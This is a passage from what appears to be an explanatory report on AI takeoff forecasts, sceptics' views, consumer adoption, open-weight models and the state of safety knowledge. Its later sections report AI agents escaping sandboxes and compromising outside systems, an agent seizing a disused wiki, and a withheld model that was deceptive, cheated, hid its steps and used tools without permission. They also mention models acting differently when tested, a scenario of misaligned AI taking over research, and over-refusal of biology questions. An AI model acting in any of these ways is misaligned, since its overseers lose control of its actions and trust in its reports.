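| 2 months | 9 months | 4 years |
| 8 months | 3 years | 16 years |

If software now triples in efficiency each year, its efficiency doubles about every eight months. A takeoff of well over a decade would therefore require both an r below 1 and little initial speed-up from automation. A severe shortage of chips could cause both. A takeoff of a few months would require automation to make research much faster immediately, even if returns diminished later.

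If better software alone couldn't sustain the process, progress would depend more on hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps produce more of them. Both are slower than improving software because companies have to build factories and equipment. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. If software could improve only as fast as that capacity grew, 10 doublings would take nearly six years. If shortages of power or money slowed the growth in chips, the takeoff would last longer still.

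The takeoff could also stall if AI gets much better at only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a chip's potential, and so can become at most twice as efficient. Or suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost falls by half, and any further savings must come from the other step. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Its first harvest may be large because the low apples are easy to reach, so early success is weak evidence of how well it would pick the higher ones.

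Superintelligence also requires more than skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. An AI that excels at such work might solve famous mathematical problems and still be worse than good managers at running a company. If it discovered better ways for AI to learn from little data, its progress could spread quickly to other fields. Otherwise it might have to gather experience outside the laboratory, which is slow.

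### Time for safety work

A shorter takeoff gives developers less time to find and fix faults in one model before it helps build the next. Anthropic finished training at least one new model, Model 4, during METR's 11-week review, according to dates in The Indian Express. If software quality doubled every month, it would increase almost sixfold during a review of that length.

Lifland and his co-authors ran into this problem when writing *AI 2027*. In its more hopeful ending, the leading company slows down to make its AI safer but is only a few months ahead of its rivals. The AI then seems to be aligned, but the company has too little time to be sure. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months, but they struggled to find a realistic way for governments to allow the delay.

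Automation also makes undetected faults more dangerous. In the scenario's other ending, misaligned AI takes over the research and builds successors that share its goals. Anthropic, which is trying to automate its research, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

AI could speed up safety research too. If it made all safety work 10 times faster, a one-year takeoff would allow as much of that work as people alone could do in a decade. But AI has so far helped most with tasks a computer can check, and it may be hard to check whether a powerful system has the intended goals. Developers would also need to know they could trust the AI doing the safety work. If people had to check its results themselves, a one-year takeoff would leave time for only four or five consecutive reviews as long as METR's,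 compared with more than 40 in a 10-year takeoff.

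## Why do some experts expect superintelligence late or never?

The forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 depend on AI taking over AI research and then improving itself faster and faster. Even Cotra's (2026) extrapolation of superintelligence within a year, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, holds only if the acceleration compounds. Sceptics, few of whom think AI is harmless, doubt that it will, but for different reasons. Some think language models are the wrong kind of machine. Others expect the pace of the world outside the laboratory to limit progress, or money and chips to run short, and some deny that "superintelligence" is any one thing a machine could have.

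### The wrong kind of machine

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A language model learns to predict the next word, while a world model would learn to predict the results of actions, such as a glass breaking when someone pushes it off a table. The world model could then compare several actions before choosing one.

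In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models are good at code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says most of the real world is much harder to predict than language (凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)).

He also compares the data. A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word. At three bytes each, that makes up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve carried about two megabytes a second:

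16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

So the child has taken in about as much data as the model, though a person would need several hundred thousand years to read the text the model was trained on. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”* (2026)).

The calculation is weaker than it looks. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, so 115 terabytes of vision contain much less new information than 115 terabytes of text. People blind from birth also become as intelligent as anyone else, though they still learn through touch and movement. Companies now train models on images and the results of running code, as well as on text. The example of the teenage driver is better evidence, because it shows how little practice people need to learn something new.

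Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts in early 2025. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But companies can also change their approach, so the survey result doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive.

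Doubters have also underestimated language models before, as superforecasters did when predicting how they would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. By November, AI completed about 40% of jobs acceptably on the freelance-job benchmark that Paul Christiano cited.

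In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* calls the claim unverified. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, treats the proof as settled and reports that Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

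LeCun expects language models to do well at mathematics, so even a correct proof would not refute his view. He expects AI to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, then a person, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). Robots that could do unfamiliar housework without special training would be much stronger evidence against his view.

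But even if LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence could arrive sooner than he expects. AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, so language models might help invent the world models that replace them. The delay would be long only if inventing world models requires the understanding of the physical world that language models lack.

LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe close to zero. He thinks the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution, and expects future AI to pursue the objectives it is given within built-in guardrails. This hope concerns systems nobody has built yet. It gives little reassurance about releasing language models, because an AI can find a flaw in a bank's software without understanding how physical objects behave.

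### Ability without reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised language models as unreliable. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) offers clear evidence for that complaint in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference. He describes two AI agents that both score 70% on a benchmark. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it almost useless for work that nobody checks. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish between the two.

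His team measured reliability separately, by testing whether agents are consistent, still work after small changes, detect their own failures, and avoid irreversible ones. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Naam's figures on real work at OpenAI and Google show a similar gap.

However, inconsistency matters less when answers are easy to check. If the second agent tries a task three times and its failures are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A computer can then pick out the correct proof or the program that passes its tests, but nobody can check three different medical diagnoses this way. Low reliability may therefore hold back AI in hospitals for much longer than in AI research, and so delay the effects of superintelligence more than its arrival.

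It also makes early release more dangerous, because people may stop checking a system that is usually right. Marcus considers AI dangerous despite its limits. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he says he doesn't worry much about extinction, since people are too diverse and resilient, but he accuses AI companies of knowingly doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous". *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he warned in October that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough.

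### The slow world outside the laboratory

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor raise another objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" for important technologies too, including electricity and the internet. They argue that such inventions change the world only after people have turned them into products and reorganised their work around them, which can take decades.

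Software is their test case because programmers adopted AI early. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing code was about a third of the work, so even if coding were instant, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but Narayanan says they release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off.

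Jobs have also lasted longer than some people predicted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. AI came close to human quality in translation nearly a decade ago, but the number of employed translators has stayed roughly stable. These cases show that highly capable AI doesn't quickly eliminate jobs. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because radiologists keep their jobs partly by doing what AI can't yet do, and a superintelligence could do that too.

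Narayanan also argues that AI could improve itself without becoming superintelligent. Testing a new treatment can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer is. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. He thinks people are already close to the limit of what is possible in a surprising number of tasks, as they are in weather forecasting. In most other tasks, he says, people are held back by their knowledge and tools, not their biology, so better AI will make people more capable too.

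These limits are real, but an AI could be superintelligent without overcoming them. An AI that designed better drugs would still have to wait for trials, but fewer of its trials might fail. Better tools also don't always keep people competitive with AI. The best chess programs, for example, now gain little from human help. Narayanan's claim covers only most tasks, and nobody has counted how many tasks are more like chess than weather forecasting.

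Narayanan's most testable prediction is that handing every well-defined AI research task to AI would cause no sudden change, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He wrote this after Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led about a quarter of its research work. He also warned that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas, so they could produce more papers while science slowed down. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects progress to speed up sharply as AI takes over more of the work.

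The companies' own data are mixed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is evidence against Narayanan's view. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

Narayanan's team has also tested AI on open-ended research. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that other researchers have solved but not yet published, so the agents can't find the answer online. Those researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, then judge the result. The agents showed weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but Narayanan doesn't base his argument on these weaknesses because they might soon disappear. In July he said AI seemed nowhere near the great flashes of insight in science, apart from a few exceptions in narrow fields. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a much bigger exception, but it would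 still be in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check.

If Narayanan is right, the wider economy would have decades to adapt. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't restrain criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate many failures. Narayanan thinks the people still involved in AI research are essential for keeping control, and that full recursive self-improvement could remove them. He would therefore rather regulate that kind of self-improvement than limit computing power. Selling early versions would be less dangerous only while buyers also kept people in charge of important decisions.

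### Running short of inputs

AI companies have improved their models partly by using far more computing power, and they can't keep increasing it at the same rate forever. In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in an online discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

Ord's reasoning concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Companies do this after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Ord estimated that they could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computing power as pre-training. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 10. The first tenfold increase raises the total from 110 to 200, less than double. The next raises it to 1,100. Companies have been in the first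 stage of this growth, which adds relatively little to the total, though Ord thought they could manage the second increase too.

More pre-training is also expensive for what it achieves. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If the error follows a power law, we can write it as

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is computing power. Ten times as much computing power then reduces the error by only about 11%. And if LeCun's figures are right, the largest models already learn from nearly all the public text on the internet. Reinforcement learning can create new training data, but mainly for tasks with answers a computer can check.

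*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that companies don't need to keep buying computing power so quickly. Better algorithms make the same chips about three times as effective each year, and better hardware multiplies that gain by 1.4. Together they increase effective computing power 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of the economy stops growing. At that rate, the millionfold increase needed to halve a model's error would still take nearly ten years. But models can become much more useful while their error falls only slightly, so halving it may not be necessary.

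A lack of money could slow AI progress before a lack of ideas does. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending must grow about 2.3-fold a year to sustain that pace, or 13-fold over three years. Electricity use would also have to grow quickly unless chips became much more efficient. New power lines and memory-chip factories take years to build, and a shortage of power or memory chips would leave expensive processors idle.

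A participant in Ord's discussion quotes OpenAI's answer that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power and then for still better models. This works only while customers' spending grows as fast as the costs.

A slowdown in the growth of computing power may cause only a short delay. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of time horizons. In the earlier extrapolation, AI's time horizon reaches a working year in July 2028. If its doubling time rose from four months to eight at the start of 2027, it would get there around the end of 2029. If computing power stopped growing entirely, the delay could be much longer.

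Ord's forecast has been partly right so far. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026, but he later estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.4-fold. He correctly foresaw that time horizons might keep growing because companies were spending more each time they ran a model, an increase that doesn't show up in benchmarks that ignore cost. The main test of his forecast comes in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how its models' ability to predict text has improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same, which would make a slowdown easier to see.

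Shortages would delay superintelligence itself, not just its effects, and give safety researchers more time. But they could also tempt companies that need revenue to pay for their next data centre to release their current models early.

### Is superintelligence one thing?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* similarly objects that the word "superintelligence" merges separate abilities into one property that developers can simply increase.

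Some predictions are open to this criticism. Common Dreams reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine might multiply numbers 1,000 times as fast as a person, but it's hard to say what it would mean to be 1,000 times better at choosing a child's school.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019, when the best-known model was GPT-2. Alexander is right that we can compare two systems without an exact scale, but his conclusion also requires progress to continue past human level in most kinds of work.

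AI progress has been uneven. Mowshowitz celebrates the Riemann proof but, in the same newsletter, calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that people who pursue a measure often lose sight of what it was meant to measure. An automated laboratory could keep raising its models' scores in mathematics and code without improving their judgment of people or politics.

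The objection works against vague talk of unlimited intelligence, but not against definitions like the one for TED-AI, which compares AI with experts task by task. If abilities are separate, as Pinker argues, AI may pass human level at different tasks in different decades, so there may be no single moment when superintelligence arrives.

An AI with such uneven abilities could still be dangerous to sell. It might be better than any human at breaking into computers but unable to run a shop. A developer that reserved its strictest precautions for "superintelligence" could release this AI without those precautions.

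## Is AI already a mass-market product, and would superintelligence become one?

AI is already a mass-market product. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one for every seven people on Earth, and the heads of OpenAI and Meta want everyone to have superintelligence. But the first superintelligence probably wouldn't be a consumer product. Developers already use their strongest models internally before selling them, and OpenAI recently decided not to release one at all. The public would more likely get a weaker or restricted version later.

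### How widely people use AI

Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. A month later OpenAI said it had more than 100 million paying users, including people whose employers pay, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. So roughly eleven out of twelve users pay nothing.

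ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and a billion at the end of August 2026. It gained another 200 million in about two months. Part of that increase may be because OpenAI had just removed the limit on text conversations for free users, as Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports.

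TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have about a billion users too, but those companies count monthly users. OpenAI also has more than two million business customers, according to CTV News.

Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users and ChatGPT took less than four, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT had an advantage, because many people had no smartphone or internet connection in Facebook's early years. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that OpenAI's user growth was still seven months behind its own projection, after a backlash against its GPT-5 model and stronger competition.

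The number of ChatGPT users doesn't show how much people rely on it, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day. The amount of text that AI models process gives a better idea. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that its service for outside developers processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is about 22 trillion a day, roughly as much text as Yann LeCun thinks a large language model is trained on in total.

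Most people don't use the strongest model. Since August, free users have had GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while subscribers can use the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than an earlier model, and Sol made 68% fewer. If the tests were comparable, Luna makes about 38 errors for every 32 by Sol, so free users get almost the same accuracy.

### Plans to give everyone superintelligence

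In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available while preventing any one person, company or country from having too much control over it. For him, solving alignment means being able to guarantee that AI systems work towards what people collectively want in the long term. His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that is good at keeping people scrolling but works against what they want in the long run.

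Altman proposes this plan tentatively, writing that the best path "might be something like" it. The plan doesn't rule out building a superintelligence before solving alignment, as long as the public gets it only after alignment is solved. He expects that "some things will go really wrong" even then, but trusts people to adapt quickly. Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not.

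Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his own plan a month later in *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals, probably through devices such as glasses. He contrasts this with unnamed rivals who would use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave people living on "a dole of its output". He promises to be rigorous about safety, but he does not make solving alignment a condition of release.

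OpenAI has since given more people access to stronger models without solving alignment first. This doesn't break Altman's plan, which is about superintelligence. But if OpenAI treats each new model as only slightly stronger than the last, there may never be an obvious moment to stop and solve alignment. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman had begun, for the first time in more than a decade, to think about what comes after superintelligence.

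Meta has become more cautious about letting people download its models. Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open source, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, saw this as a sign that Meta might open-source less. According to Epoch AI's table of models, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a service that outsiders can use but not download. Meta still supports open-weight models in principle. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, reports that it signed an open letter in their favour, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies.

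A superintelligence sold as a service would be personal only in a limited sense, because the company that owned it could change it, restrict it or switch it off. Alexander points out that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and he compares the alternative to serfdom under a corporation.

### Falling prices

Superintelligence could also become a mass-market product because the price of a given level of ability tends to fall, even if the best model at any time stays expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which is nearly as advanced as the larger GPT-6.1 Astra and costs a fifth as much, according to TVN24. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices in October, and MiniMax claimed a 70% cost reduction, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

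A few price cuts don't establish a trend. One estimate in the debate over Toby Ord's forecasts was that better algorithms and hardware together make a dollar of computing about 4.2 times as effective each year. If the cost of running models fell at that rate and companies passed on all the savings, the price of a given level of ability would fall by about three-quarters a year.

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to eventually approach the cost of the electricity it uses. He says an average ChatGPT query takes 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for about 20,000 queries. But an AI agent that works for hours uses far more electricity than a short answer, and this estimate leaves out the cost of the chips.

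Heavy use of the strongest models is still very expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, or about $50,000 in a working month. If the first superintelligence costs that much to use, the price would have to fall 2,500-fold before a $20 monthly subscription could cover it. That would take about five and a half years if prices fell 4.2-fold a year. If better software halved the cost every month during a fast takeoff, the same drop would take less than a year.

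But the price also depends on demand. If a bank would pay $50,000 a month to use a superintelligence and there were too few chips to serve everyone, the system's owner would have little reason to charge $20 a month.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models also make powerful AI cheap, because anyone can copy them for free. The best ones are a few months behind the best closed models. We can measure this lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out five months earlier.

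Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated the lag for two newer models.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Capabilities index | 3 months |
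| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Assembling IKEA furniture from photos | About 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The gap may be larger than four months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models were eight points behind on its index, which is more than six months of progress at the usual 15 points a year. Alexander puts the lag at about six months. The lag may be longer on real work, because developers can train their models for public tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, recently rebuilt its index to make this harder, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

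Still, open-weight models have become useful for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the famous open-weight model released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they thought that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

If the lag between closed and downloadable models stayed the same, anyone could download a superintelligence within about half a year of the first closed release. But the lag could grow during a takeoff, because the leading company would have a stronger AI than anyone else to help with its research. The public would also wait longer if the company used its superintelligence internally for months before releasing it.

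Most people could not run the strongest open-weight models at home, because a computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory. Compressed to four bits each, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte. At that compression, Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer has. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, needs about 118 gigabytes, more than most home computers have.

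OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls in between and would fit on an expensive workstation. It scored 141 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025, about the same as a closed OpenAI model from six months earlier. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. People without a powerful computer can rent one, so home hardware limits hobbyists more than it limits companies or criminals.

### The early dispute over openness

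OpenAI began in December 2015 with a plan to give powerful AI away. Its co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk, said in an interview that a world with many AIs would be safer than a world with one. Altman expected OpenAI's AI to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be "open source and useable by everyone". He thought the many AIs belonging to other people would stop any villain who misused it.

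Alexander objected the same month in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it's safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good can win only by starting well ahead, for example because the best researchers have joined Dr. Good's side. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the unfinished AI and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

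The argument assumes that AI could jump quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that a superintelligence would be hard to control. Alexander accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness helps stop one company from gaining too much power. But he thought a monopoly was a much smaller danger than human extinction.

Some people at OpenAI had similar worries. In an email quoted by Willison (2024), co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, even if OpenAI kept the science secret.

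*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing power. If so, a careless person with a copy of the code could do little without the hardware. Hibbard was more worried about large, secret AI projects. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) noted that AI safety researchers also disagreed, and that many people feared letting a small group build AGI and choose its values.

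Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), separated the control problem from the problem of making sure that whoever controls an AI uses it for the common good. He thought openness would probably make the control problem worse. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers will be more closely matched, so a less careful rival might overtake a leader who spends, say, six months making an otherwise finished AI safer.

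More competitors make it more likely that at least one will refuse to wait. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. A close race also makes it harder to use safety measures that slow an AI down.

On the second problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. But he doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, because they may share the same fault if they are all built from the same published code. He favoured openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals, because neither helps a careless rival much.

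The current lag partly supports Bostrom's worry. If a leading company paused for six months, open-weight developers might reach its current level before the pause ended, and closed rivals would probably do so sooner. But Hibbard was right about computing power. Alexander now says he objected in 2015 because he imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and turn anyone into a leading developer. Today people can use a downloaded model, but they need enormous computing power to train a better one.

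Alexander is now neutral about open-weight models. He argues that if the closed models were aligned, the lag before open-weight models caught up would give the closed models' developers about six months to warn people and prepare defences. But he writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. He doubts open-weight models will last, because he expects governments to ban them after the first serious disaster involving one. He admits AI might improve too quickly for a small disaster to come before a very large one.

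### What developers keep for themselves

Developers don't always sell their strongest models straight away. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the three unreleased models that METR studied are examples. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased.

Companies also restrict what customers can do with the models they sell, so a model may be far more capable than its customers see. Alexander reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable was quick to refuse biology questions, which he attributes to the company's fear of bioterrorism, although it now handles them a little less awkwardly.

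The clearest case of a withheld model is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI called off its release the day before the company's annual conference in September 2026, according to TVN24, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The model departed from its instructions too often and tended to cheat. It did not always reveal the steps it took, and it sometimes used outside tools without asking permission, even when this was risky.

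This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch because its model is poorly aligned. But OpenAI had an easy alternative. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as capable, much cheaper and better at following instructions. A company would lose far more by withholding a superintelligence if it had nothing similar to sell.

### Would the first superintelligence be for sale?

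A company with the first superintelligence would have to divide its chips between customers and its own research. Serving customers would bring in revenue, but using the chips for research could help the company build a stronger model before its rivals did. Selling access would also let those rivals use the superintelligence in their own research. The faster the takeoff, the more the company would gain by keeping the system to itself.

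Competition could push companies to sell a superintelligence. If several built one within months of each other, any that refused to sell could lose its customers to the rest. Today's leading developers are close enough in capability that such a race is plausible, unless a very fast takeoff puts one far ahead.

Even a short delay could leave the public far behind. If software quality doubled every month, a product based on four-month-old software would be one-sixteenth as efficient as the company's internal system. Customers might be astonished by a new AI that the company already considered obsolete.

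People could also benefit from a superintelligence without having access to it, much as Sutskever suggested. A company could use one to design drugs and sell only the drugs. Doctors could test each drug before patients took it, but those tests wouldn't prevent the company from losing control of the AI. Keeping the AI to itself would also give the company enormous power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends acting now to keep the most advanced AI available to many parties within and across countries, so it doesn't treat wide access as certain.

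If governments don't intervene, a company that builds superintelligence seems more likely to use it internally for months and then sell a restricted version than to release it immediately or keep it secret permanently. Whether the public could then buy superintelligence would depend on the restrictions. A system that refused to do biology or cybersecurity might still be superintelligent at most other work. If the company also reserved AI research, advanced mathematics and long independent projects for itself, customers would be buying something much weaker, even if it were sold as superintelligence.

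## How well is the safety of AI systems understood?

Developers can fix many faults in AI systems once they know about them, but they can't yet predict how a new model will behave, be sure it has no hidden aims, or reliably estimate the chance that it will cause a disaster. In September 2026 OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. If a company sold a restricted superintelligence, its customers would have to take the restrictions on trust, because nobody yet knows how to prove they would hold.

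### What understanding would require

To understand a system's safety, developers must be able to predict how it will fail, even in untested conditions, and put an upper limit on the chance of a severe failure. They must also detect any aims that the system hides, because a failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

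The International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared by more than 100 experts with support from over 30 countries and international bodies, found that tests of AI often fail to predict how it performs in the real world, according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The report also found that many safeguards are improving and that models invent facts less often than before, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

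Tests can mislead because they are simpler than real use. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test of single questions, then give the same information to someone who spends an hour gradually changing the subject. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in a paper of 13 November 2026 and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

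Developers also struggle to predict how their own next model will differ from the last. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was poorly aligned. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but only after the model was finished, which suggests the company did not understand how training shapes a model's honesty well enough to predict the result.

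Two incidents in 2026 showed that OpenAI had also misjudged what its agents could do. In July, agents in a cybersecurity test bypassed their internet restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, another agent reached the internet during training and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI had relied on sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate a model from other systems. It concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

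Nobody outside the companies can calculate how common such behaviour is, because that would require a complete list of incidents and the number of tasks the AI agents had attempted. In September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training or testing, including invented data and hidden mistakes, but it warned that they did not show how often misbehaviour occurs. Earlier that month Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and that officials chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI said this was not a security incident.

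### Detecting hidden aims

A model has a hidden aim if it behaves well in tests but would pursue a different aim given the chance. Ordinary tests are bad at detecting hidden aims because, AAP reports, some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

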